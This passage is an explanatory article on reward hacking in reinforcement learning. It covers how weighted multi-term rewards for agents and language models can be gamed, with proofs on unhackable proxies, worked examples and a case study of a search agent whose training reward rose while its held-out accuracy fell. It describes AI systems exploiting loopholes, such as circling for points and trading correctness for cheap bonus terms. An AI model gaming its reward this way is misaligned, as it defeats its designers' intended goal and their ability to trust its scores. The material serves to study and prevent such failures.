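# Can reward functions with several weighted terms be gamed, and how can a reward design be tested for loopholes?

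## What is a reward with several weighted terms, and what counts as gaming it?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error. A rule called the reward function gives the system's behaviour a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The policy is the system's own rule for choosing actions or answers, which training changes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gains points for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and loses points if it breaks the mug. Nobody programs its movements, which it learns from the scores of many attempts.

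Developers also train large language models this way, after the models have learned to predict text. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question and the reward function scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the spread of the group's scores. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The algorithm sees only each answer's final score, so training can't use any information that the reward function drops when computing it.

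### Terms and weights

One number has to cover everything the designers care about, and the usual way to produce it is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each r is a term, one scored part of the reward, such as correctness. Each w is the weight that multiplies its term before the terms are added. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping the weights fixed throughout training as common practice. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which policy scores best, because doubling all of them doubles every total and leaves the ranking unchanged.

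Terms come in several kinds, and a single reward often mixes them.

| Kind of term | What it scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether the system did the task | The final answer matches a reference answer |
| Progress bonus | A step on the way to the outcome | Points for each target hit along a race course |
| Penalty | Something the designers want less of | A deduction for each web search |
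| Format | The shape of the output | The answer sits inside the required tags |
| Learned score | Quality, as estimated by a model trained to predict people's ratings | A score for helpfulness |
| Rubric criterion | One item on a list written for a particular task | A medical answer states the maximum dose |

A rubric is itself a weighted sum. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses positive weights for criteria that describe something desirable and negative weights for those that describe something undesirable. A language model acts as the verifier, the program or model that decides whether a term's condition is met. The score adds the weights of the desirable criteria that an answer meets to the absolute values of the weights of the undesirable criteria that it avoids. This total is divided by the sum of the absolute values of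 all the weights. For example, if the weights are 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

Published rewards can nest one weighted sum inside another. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. The reward's main term is a rubric score, and three smaller terms cover citations, searches and format. The citation term is 0.6 times a measure of how well the cited passages support the claims, plus 0.4 times the share of citations that point to a source the model retrieved. The format term gives 0.5 for a properly marked final answer, 0.3 for at least one citation in the right form and 0.2 for at least one valid search query. The search term grows with the number of searches, up to three.

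*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models, describes a search agent whose reward has five terms. Correctness has a weight of 1.0. A grounding term adds points when the answer's words overlap with the retrieved passages, and three penalties subtract points for the number of tool calls, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. Verma penalizes tool calls to discourage the agent from flooding the search tool, while Shao and colleagues, in *DR Tulu*, reward searching up to a limit so that the model gathers evidence from more than one search. Each choice is based on a guess about which failure is more likely.

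### Why designers add terms

The desired outcome may occur too rarely for an agent to learn from it. NetHack is a computer game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect this, but as Dharna and colleagues explain, agents achieve it so seldom that rewarding it alone gives them no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which rises as the player kills monsters, collects gold and descends. More generally, Booth, Knox and colleagues write that the true measure of a task is often sparse, perhaps 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and that experts replace it with a denser reward they arrive at by ad hoc trial and error.

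An outcome term also doesn't measure how the system reached the outcome. Verma first trained the search agent on correctness alone, and its accuracy stalled below that of a smaller published system. He points out that two agents can have the same accuracy when one searches and reads while the other ignores the search tool and answers from memory. A correctness term scores them equally, although the second will fail on questions whose answers it never memorised.

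Designers may want several things at once. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that "no single signal captures everything one wants." Their examples include a mathematical answer that should be correct and short, and a program that should pass its tests and run fast.

Extra terms can also steady training, but the easy ones can account for most of the gain in reward. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tracked each term separately while a model learned to write programs. The format and syntax terms rose quickly and levelled off early, which gave training a steady signal when few programs worked. But most of the rise in total reward came from those easy terms, and the term based on running the code improved little.

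Some progress bonuses can speed up learning while provably leaving the best policy unchanged. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, which covers bonuses of the form F = γφ(s′) − φ(s). The current situation is s, the next one is s′, φ is any fixed score for situations, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Leaving the discount aside, a move to a better situation earns points and a move back loses them. The best policy stays the same because a trip that ends where it began earns a total bonus of zero.

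Most added terms lack this form. Designers add a citation term or a length penalty to change the system's behaviour, and it may change that behaviour in ways they did not foresee. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit.

Adding the terms also loses information. Suppose correctness, format and length each add 1 to the reward if satisfied. An answer that satisfies only one of them then scores 1, whether it is correct, well formatted or the right length. Yuan and colleagues stress that this can mislead training even when every term measures something desirable.

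### What counts as gaming

A reward only approximates the designers' intended goal. Reward hacking, or gaming the reward, is raising the reward in a way that does not serve that goal, or harms it. Doing the task badly and getting a low reward is not gaming. A loophole is a flaw in the reward that makes gaming possible, and an exploit is a behaviour that uses the loophole. Li and colleagues use a formal definition from earlier work by Skalse and others, in which a reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true objective.

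OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an early and often-repeated case. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. They assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

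The game counted every target correctly, but hitting targets was a poor stand-in for racing. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the problem to a progress bonus that changed the best policy. This fits Ng's result, because the boat could return to the same spot with more points each time, which a bonus of Ng's form does not allow. A prize for finishing would have helped only if it exceeded everything the agent could collect by circling.

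In other cases, the designers reward the right thing but measure it badly. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a robotic claw, filmed from a single angle, and judged whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. The experimenters fixed the problem without changing the goal, by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

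Mahmoud and colleagues make the same distinction for rubrics. They call it verifier failure when the model that checks the criteria during training gives a false positive, crediting something that stronger judges reject. They call it a rubric-design limitation when even strong judges, applying the rubric faithfully, favour answers that strong judges without the rubric rate worse overall. A design flaw can also lie in the weights alone. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents a classification by Pan and colleagues (2022), which lists misweighting as one of three types of reward error.

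Different flaws in a reward need different repairs. A more accurate verifier would not have fixed the boat race, and adjusting the weights would not have helped the human judges, who saw only one camera view. Dharna and colleagues also describe cases where the reward is reasonable but the agent avoids doing the task by exploiting a bug in its environment, which usually requires fixing the environment. They concede that the boundary between reward flaws and environment bugs is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment define the task together.

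### A worked example

A hypothetical question-answering assistant can search the web. Its reward gives 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.3 for a citation that supports the answer's claim, and 0.2 for the right format, and subtracts 0.1 for each search. The assistant can answer in two ways. The careful strategy uses four searches, gets 40 percent of questions right and gives a supporting citation 90 percent of the time. The shortcut uses one search, takes a claim from whatever that search returns and cites it. It gets 10 percent of questions right, and its citations always support the claim. Both strategies always use the right format.

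| Term | Careful way | Cheap way |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (weight 1.0) | 1.0 × 0.40 = 0.40 | 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Supported citation (weight 0.3) | 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27 | 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.30 |
| Format (weight 0.2) | 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.20 |
| Searches (weight −0.1 each) | −0.1 × 4 = −0.40 | −0.1 × 1 = −0.10 |
| **Average reward** | **0.47** | **0.50** |

Training that raises the average reward favours the approach with fewer searches, although it is right only a quarter as often as the careful one. Switching from the careful approach lowers the correctness term by 0.30, but the saved searches add back exactly 0.30, and slightly better citations add another 0.03. With these weights, one fewer search makes up for a drop of ten percentage points in correct answers. Whoever chose 0.1 as a small penalty for waste probably did not intend that trade-off.

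The loophole is hard to see in individual answers because every correct answer scores above every wrong one. A correct answer with a citation after four searches scores 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.1, and it still scores 0.8 without a supported citation. A wrong answer with a citation after one search scores 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4. The loophole comes from the wrong answers, which make up 60 percent of the four-search method's output and 90 percent of the one-search method's. A wrong answer with a citation after four searches scores only 0.1, less than the same answer after one search. Because no gate limits the citation and format points to correct answers, the one-search method collects them on every question.

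All the verifiers in this example work perfectly. The citations do support their claims, and the claims mostly don't answer the question. The flaw is in what the reward gives credit for. If the citation verifier accepted any passage on the same topic, the measurement would be flawed too, because some of the shortcut's 100 percent would be false positives.

Whether answering after one search counts as gaming depends on the intended goal. It does if the designers want correct answers. If they were building a rough first-pass tool, where each search was expensive and wrong answers did little harm, 10 percent correct for one search might be the tradeoff they intended, and the same two totals would show the reward working as intended. The reward alone cannot distinguish these cases. That takes a held-out measure, which is a measure of the intended goal that is never used as reward. Here it could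 be the share of correct answers on questions kept out of training, which would fall from 40 percent to 10 percent as the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.50.

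## Could any set of terms and weights be impossible to game?

The search assistant in the worked example went wrong under one particular set of weights. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined what it means for a reward to leave nothing to exploit. They proved that, unless something limits which policies are available, a reward can meet this definition only if it ranks behaviour exactly as the intended goal does, whatever its terms and weights.

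### What "unhackable" means

Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions for the same environment. The true reward is an imagined perfect score for the intended goal, and the proxy is the reward that training uses. A policy's expected return, J, is the total reward it collects on average. A hackable proxy, as defined earlier, is one where some switch of policy, from π to π′, raises the proxy return and lowers the true one:

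J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. Under this definition, a switch that raises one return and leaves the other unchanged does not count as hacking.

Two kinds of proxy are trivially unhackable. The first ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, but to write one the designers must have captured the goal completely. The second is a constant reward, which is unhackable because no change of policy can raise it, but it teaches the policy nothing. The question is whether any useful proxy lies between these extremes.

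A two-term example shows the difficulty. Let p be the share of an assistant's answers that are correct and q the share with a supporting citation. Suppose the designers value the two equally, so the true reward is p + q, but they reward only p.

| Policy | p | q | Reward (p) | True reward (p + q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Switching from A to B raises the reward by 0.10 but lowers the true reward, which measures what the designers want, by 0.60. Adding the citation term with a weight of 0.9, which is slightly too low, shrinks the loophole but doesn't close it. A policy can still raise p by 0.100 and let q fall by 0.105, which raises the reward by 0.100 − 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.0055 and lowers the true reward by 0.005.

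The weights determine how much of one term a policy can give up for a gain in another without losing reward. Here a policy can give up 1/0.9, or about 1.11, points of q for each point of p, while the designers would accept a loss of only 1. Any exchange between those two rates is a hack, and only a weight of exactly 1 rules out all such exchanges.

### Why almost every proxy fails

The same thing happens in any environment because returns are linear. A visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in situation s, with later visits discounted. The return multiplies each visit count by the reward for that action and adds the results:

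J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

In the example, p and q play the part of the visit counts and the weights play the part of R.

A short proof by contradiction uses linearity. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. An agent could toss a coin at the start and follow the best policy on heads and the worst on tails. Under each reward, its expected return is exactly halfway between the worst and the best.

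Suppose a third policy is 60 percent of the way up the proxy scale but only 40 percent of the way up the true scale. It beats the coin-tossing agent on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. If the two positions were closer together but still different, an agent tossing a differently weighted coin would fall between them. For the proxy to be unhackable, then, every policy must be equally far up both scales, which means the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

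The coin toss only works if the agent remembers the result. Many agents instead choose afresh in each situation, and averaging their action probabilities has a different effect. In a hallway, averaging "always go left" with "always go right" produces an agent that wanders back and forth.

Skalse and colleagues therefore prove a second version for agents without memory. Each reward increases fastest in one direction in the space of visit counts. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. Any set of policies with volume, meaning room to adjust the action probabilities slightly in every direction, contains such a step.

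The result still holds if we consider only the policies that training should keep, which are those that score close to the best possible proxy return. It also holds if we consider only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets still have volume.

### What remains possible for a short list of policies

The proof relies on making small adjustments to policies, which isn't possible within a finite list of them. Skalse and colleagues show that if at least two policies on such a list have different visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They construct the proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently become tied, stopping before any pair swaps places.

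In the two-term example, suppose that an assistant is either always or never correct, and either always or never supports its answer. Leaving out the citation term is then safe. Any switch that raises the reward without that term takes p from 0 to 1 and lowers q by at most 1, so the true reward never falls.

Whether a proxy reward is unhackable depends on the exact true values. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, although the true values are 2.5 and 3.

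A designer could check this only by knowing the true values, which the proxy was meant to replace. The list of policies also has to be complete. A language model samples its answers, and training shifts the probabilities gradually, so the list has to include policies such as an assistant that is correct 60 percent of the time.

### What happens to the qualities that no term covers

These proofs show that a harmful switch exists, but training won't necessarily make it. An assistant rewarded only for correct answers could still cite well if citing took nothing away from getting answers right. The unrewarded quality predictably suffers when it and the rewarded quality depend on the same limited resource.

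In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), people care about several attributes of the world, the reward includes only some of them, and a resource limit means that the attributes cannot all rise indefinitely. The paper proves that if optimisation settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, spend the freed resource on a rewarded attribute and score higher.

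Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. In the simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens whichever two attributes they reward.

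The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the reward is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.1. A system that started with a total of 17 would therefore end up worse than it began, even if it improved along the way.

How bad the outcome gets depends on how far the attributes omitted from the reward can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. An omitted attribute that can drop only slightly does limited damage.

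They also describe ways to avoid this problem, all of which add something beyond a fixed reward. The system could hold constant every attribute the reward doesn't mention, although they concede that this is hard when those attributes are numerous and unknown. Alternatively, people could keep rewriting the reward to cover whatever matters most at the moment. That guarantees improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the system might waste resources, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

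Economists had already found the same problem in the workplace. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, ask why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. They argue that incentive pay leads workers with several tasks to shift effort towards the ones that are easy to measure. A school that paid teachers by test results could get better results but less of the other work it wants from them, so a flat salary might serve it better.

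The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage in reinforcement learning is a constant reward, which is unhackable but useless for training. A fixed wage can still work for a teacher, who may teach well out of professional pride.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this economic model to AI. An output has N qualities, the evaluation measures only K of them, and the system divides a limited budget of effort among all N. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, stands for how far the evaluation drives behaviour. The remaining share, 1 − λ, comes from goals that the system has already absorbed, rather like the teacher's pride. If the designers give quality i a value of wᵢ and the evaluation gives it a weight of rᵢ, the system behaves as though its weight were

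- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one

They prove that each unmeasured quality gets no more effort than it would under the ideal allocation, and that total value is lower. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, one is measured at the right weight and the other is not measured, and results grow as the square root of effort. At λ = 0.5, the unmeasured quality gets 20 percent of the effort instead of half, and total value falls by about 5 percent. At λ = 0.9, it gets about 1 percent, and total value falls by about 23 percent.

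Wang and Huang's theorem supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium no patch can remove. The theorem compares the trained system with an ideal one, and a system can fall short of the ideal while being much better than it was before training. The result also weakens when effort on a measured quality improves an unmeasured one, as careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence. It doesn't apply when the evaluation covers every quality, which Wang and Huang consider possible in formal verification, where a program checks a proof.

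Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair does, ten tools add at least 55 qualities to check, and twenty add at least 210. Few evaluation budgets grow that quickly. They argue that having a single judge score the whole run doesn't solve this, because one number gives the system only one dimension of feedback.

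That answer is unconvincing, because in their model the designers' own goal is also one number, a weighted sum of all the qualities. A judge that measured that sum accurately would cause no distortion. The hard part is building an accurate judge, and the number of scores a judge produces is little indication of its accuracy.

A sum hides which terms an answer satisfied, as the earlier example of three equal terms showed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes hacking to this kind of information loss, which occurs in any single score that stands in for many human criteria. The paper calls this the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce.

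In a weighted sum, another term can push directly toward the fabricated argument. If a correctness term scores the two arguments equally and a small length penalty applies, the fabricated argument gets the higher total reward whenever it is shorter. The tie was harmless under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but the penalty turns it into a loophole.

Compression is still a hypothesis about what causes many different failures. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety in language models and also found the mismatch between proxy and target a useful organising idea. But they do not claim that the failures share one settled cause, and they want evidence of the mechanism in each case.

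### Progress bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A progress bonus can be gamed even if its weight is small, because an agent may collect it at every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small environment in which a terminal goal gives a large reward, M, and an intermediate state, useful only for reaching that goal, has a true reward of −1. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of M/20 in the intermediate state. An agent that goes on to the terminal goal receives M and then spends a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward is low. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays in the intermediate state, where it receives a true reward of −1 per step.

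Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that the potential-based bonuses described earlier, γφ(s′) − φ(s), avoid this problem. Klassen's 2016 lecture on the paper, which has the same title, illustrates the problem with a bicycle that can move forwards or backwards along a line of positions. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal.

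Suppose a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. Going forward one step and back again then earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which the same mistake led an agent to ride in circles around its starting point.

The fix is to give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and make the bonus for each move equal to the change in potential. Forward moves still earn 3 extra points, but backward moves now lose 3, so the round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did without a bonus.

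The general proof is a sum in which the middle terms cancel. Over three steps, starting at s₀ and discounting each later bonus by another factor of γ, the bonuses add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] = γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel, so the route between the first and last situations doesn't affect the total. Over an endless run with γ below 1 and φ bounded, the end term shrinks to zero and the total is −φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in the same situation gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same, including those that are only nearly optimal. The original and modified rewards are therefore equivalent in Skalse and colleagues' sense, and the exception fits within their theorem.

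Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

The guarantee can fail if γ is 1 or if runs stop after a fixed number of steps, because the end term does not vanish by itself. A policy could then gain by stopping in a situation with a high potential. Setting the potential to zero at every ending removes this gain.

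Potential-based bonuses do not fix a flawed reward. If the original reward encourages circling a lagoon, the modified one does too. The bonuses also don't guarantee that training finds the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, the bonuses have the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how much each action is worth. They can help an agent learn sooner, but a badly chosen potential can slow it down.

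Potential-based bonuses also cannot express a new goal. A designer who adds a citation term wants to change the best policy, and these bonuses are guaranteed not to change it. Suppose a model writes one answer and receives one score at the end. If the potential is zero at the ending, the total bonus depends only on the question, so every answer to that question gets the same bonus, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's average score.

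### Guarantees relative to a reference policy

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because a single pair of policies can make a proxy hackable even if training would never find those policies. They point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it does no harm that a climate-solving policy would score badly on dishes. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

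*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking relative to a base policy whose behaviour designers have already seen, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Hacking happens when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

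In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. But when self-driving cars are trained to maximise average speed, they learn to block the on-ramp, which keeps the traffic already on the motorway moving quickly while other cars cannot join.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this definition to prove that the proxy's improvement, minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, sets a lower limit on the improvement in true return. The penalty measures changes in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. To use the result with confidence, a designer needs some idea of the correlation, which requires some measure of the true goal under the base policy.

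What counts as hacking also depends on the base policy. In the search assistant example, the one-search shortcut is a hack if the base policy is the careful strategy. If the base policy got only 5 percent of questions right, the shortcut would be an improvement, because it gets 10 percent right.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that uses a reference policy to correct the reward itself. The method trains a policy on the designer's reward, collects preferences between that policy's runs and the reference policy's, and learns a correction to add to the reward. The correction mainly lowers the score of behaviour that the reward had overrated. The method then repeats these steps.

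They prove that once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. Roughly, if the reference runs were better, the corrected reward would score them higher and training would move the policy towards them. The corrected reward is then unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, relative to only these two policies.

The proof assumes that training finds the best policy for each corrected reward and that the method compares every pair of runs. It also assumes that preferences contain no errors and reflect how far each run falls short of optimal behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this last assumption strong for their own experiments, where simulated judges compared whole runs and sometimes made mistakes.

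The method's repaired rewards nevertheless produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four simulated tasks and matched or beat every competing method. In one task, which simulated a pandemic, the original reward left out the political cost of lockdowns, and the policy trained on it kept strict lockdowns even when infections were low.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained for longer on the repaired rewards. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually got worse in the fourth task, where the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. They had repaired the rewards by comparing the reference only with policies that shorter training could reach.

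## How do weighted sums get gamed in practice?

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every reward function allows some harmful change of policy. Training favours such a change only if it raises the total reward. For a weighted sum, you can work out when that happens with a short calculation.

### How much accuracy a policy can trade away

Let w be the weight of the correctness term. Suppose a new policy lowers the share of correct answers by d and collects G more points per answer from all the other terms together. Its reward changes by G − w × d, so the new policy scores higher whenever

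G > w × d

If accuracy has weight w in the sum, a gain of G from the other terms raises the total reward as long as accuracy falls by less than G/w.

For the search assistant's shortcut, d is 0.30 and G is 0.33, so the shortcut beats the careful strategy at a correctness weight of 1.0. The two tie at a weight of 0.33/0.30 = 1.1, where each averages 0.51, and the careful strategy wins at 1.2.

That small change removes one shortcut, but stopping a policy that gained the same 0.33 while losing less accuracy would require a much larger weight.

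| Accuracy lost | Correctness weight at which a gain of 0.33 breaks even |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 1.1 |
| 10 points | 3.3 |
| 5 points | 6.6 |
| 1 point | 33 |

Policies near the bottom of the table are plausible because extra searches usually help less and less. If the last three searches rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one, dropping them lowers accuracy only slightly and still saves 0.30.

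A weight above 33 would protect even that last point, but the assistant would then make three more searches on every question to get one more question in a hundred right, or about 300 searches per extra correct answer. Many designers would call that waste. The weight determines how many extra searches the reward function will accept for one more correct answer.

A larger accuracy weight w limits the damage. In the example, the other terms add at most 0.5 to the reward per answer, for a perfect citation record, perfect format and no searches. The careful strategy already gets 0.07 from them, so switching to another strategy can gain at most 0.43 more. Any switch that raises the total reward therefore loses less than 0.43/w in accuracy, which is 4.3 percentage points at a weight of 10 and 1.3 points at a weight of 33.

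These calculations use averages over all questions, but GRPO compares answers to the same question, which creates another problem. Suppose the assistant writes four wrong answers to a hard question. Each has a supported citation and the right format, and they use one, two, four and four searches, so they score 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The correctness term adds zero to each score, whatever its weight. The one-search answer scores above the group's average, so training makes answers like it more likely, and GRPO enlarges the difference by dividing by the group's small spread.

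If the assistant had a 40 percent chance of answering each question correctly, fewer than 2 percent of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer. At 10 percent accuracy, 43 percent of groups would. The correctness term therefore puts less pressure on a policy to recover accuracy once it has lost it.

### A search agent whose reward rose while its accuracy fell

The fullest published account of this kind of failure in a reward with several terms concerns a search agent that Verma trained, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The reward's correctness term is F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer from 0 to 1, so a partly right answer earns partial credit. The other four terms, grounding and the three penalties, apply whether or not the answer is right.

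At first, the agent behaved better with this reward than when trained on correctness alone. Verma tracked the training score and, on held-out questions, exact match, which counts only answers that match the reference.

| Training step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding improving, searches under control |
| 1000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one search |
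| 1302 | Collapse | Poor | Answers too long and cut off |
| 1416 | Collapse again | Poor | Maximum length already doubled |

Between steps 500 and 1000, the agent lost 6.9 points of exact match, about a quarter of its correct answers, while its training score rose. This resembles the shortcut in the worked example, where the agent searches once and answers in words taken from the results. Correctness had a weight of 1.0, so if F1 fell as far as exact match, the other terms needed to add only 0.069 more per answer to offset the drop.

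Verma's formula leaves the other four weights as symbols, so the actual trade-off rate cannot be calculated from it. Part of the gap may also come from the correctness term itself, because an answer that contains the right name plus several extra words keeps much of its F1 score but fails exact match.

Verma's text and table differ on two points. He writes that reward and accuracy separated around step 1302, but in his table exact match has already fallen by step 1000, and step 1302 marks the later collapse. He also writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but the table shows about one search at step 1000. The table fits the reward better, since the reward deducted points for every extra tool call.

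When answers began running past the length limit, Verma first suspected the limit itself. An answer cut off before its final line scores zero for correctness, which could explain a sudden failure. He doubled the limit, but the collapse returned at step 1416, so he concluded that the reward's structure was at fault.

That test makes the length limit an unlikely root cause, but it doesn't show that the reward caused the collapse. Verma also describes training failures in which the model settles on a few habitual outputs and stops exploring, and writes that these can ruin a run even under a better reward. The collapse may therefore have had several causes. The earlier loss of accuracy is stronger evidence of gaming, because the training score was rising at the time.

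His measurements are also noisy. Early in the project he compared saved copies of the model on about 36 questions per benchmark, and he later moved to 500. The table does not show how many questions its two averages are based on. If he used 36 questions on each of the six benchmarks he reports, the margin of error on the fall would be about 8 points either way, which is larger than the fall. With 500 questions each, it would be about 2 points.

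Verma found that two evaluations of one later checkpoint, each with 500 questions per benchmark, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent. He has not reconciled the difference, which is larger than the drop he attributes to gaming. Comparisons made with a single evaluation procedure can still be sound, but the absolute figures deserve little weight.

Repeated runs would help confirm a difference between two designs. Verma measured a spread of about 5 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. By the standard formula he gives, confirming a 6.9-point difference would take about nine runs of each design. His account is a detailed example of the failure, but it covers one author's work on a small number of runs, so it provides little basis for estimating how often the failure happens.

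### Does changing the weights only move the exploit?

Verma argues that as long as the terms other than correctness reward wrong answers, a model can always earn some mix of them without being correct, and "re-tuning the weights moves the exact hack around." His fix changes how the terms combine, so that the other four add reward only to the extent that the answer is correct.

The calculation above partly supports this. No finite weight rules out every loss of accuracy that raises the total reward. But points within reach are not always worth taking, and a higher weight shrinks the largest loss of accuracy that can raise the total. In the example, raising the weight from 1 to 10 would turn a possible collapse in accuracy into a loss of at most 4.3 points, so the higher weight does more than move the exploit.

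Verma's ablations, in which he removed or changed one part of the design at a time, give some evidence on both sides. In one, he trained on F1 alone, which is the same as setting the other four weights to zero. The earlier failure had been too few searches, but now the agent made far more than it needed, many of them near repeats, without becoming more accurate. He stopped the run at around step 600. This ablation is the best support for his claim, but extra searches earned nothing under that reward, so the behaviour looks more like waste that the reward didn't discourage than like an exploit.

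In another ablation, Verma replaced the repaired reward with the plain weighted sum. The agent kept training but did worse than with the repaired reward. This suggests that the plain sum reduced accuracy but did not cause the collapse at step 1302 by itself.

Apart from the run with F1 alone, none of these ablations varied the weights within the plain sum. A direct test would train the same agent with correctness weighted at, for example, 1, 3 and 10, and compare held-out accuracy and search counts. Verma calls fixed weights brittle because the wrong values give correctness too much or too little influence. This suggests that tuning will be difficult, but also that some values work better than others.

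### Penalties that work as fees

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, gives changing the weights as its first remedy. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an automatic evaluator scores each version. AlphaEvolve searches for better programs, while reinforcement learning trains a policy, but both optimize a single score, so the same calculation applies.

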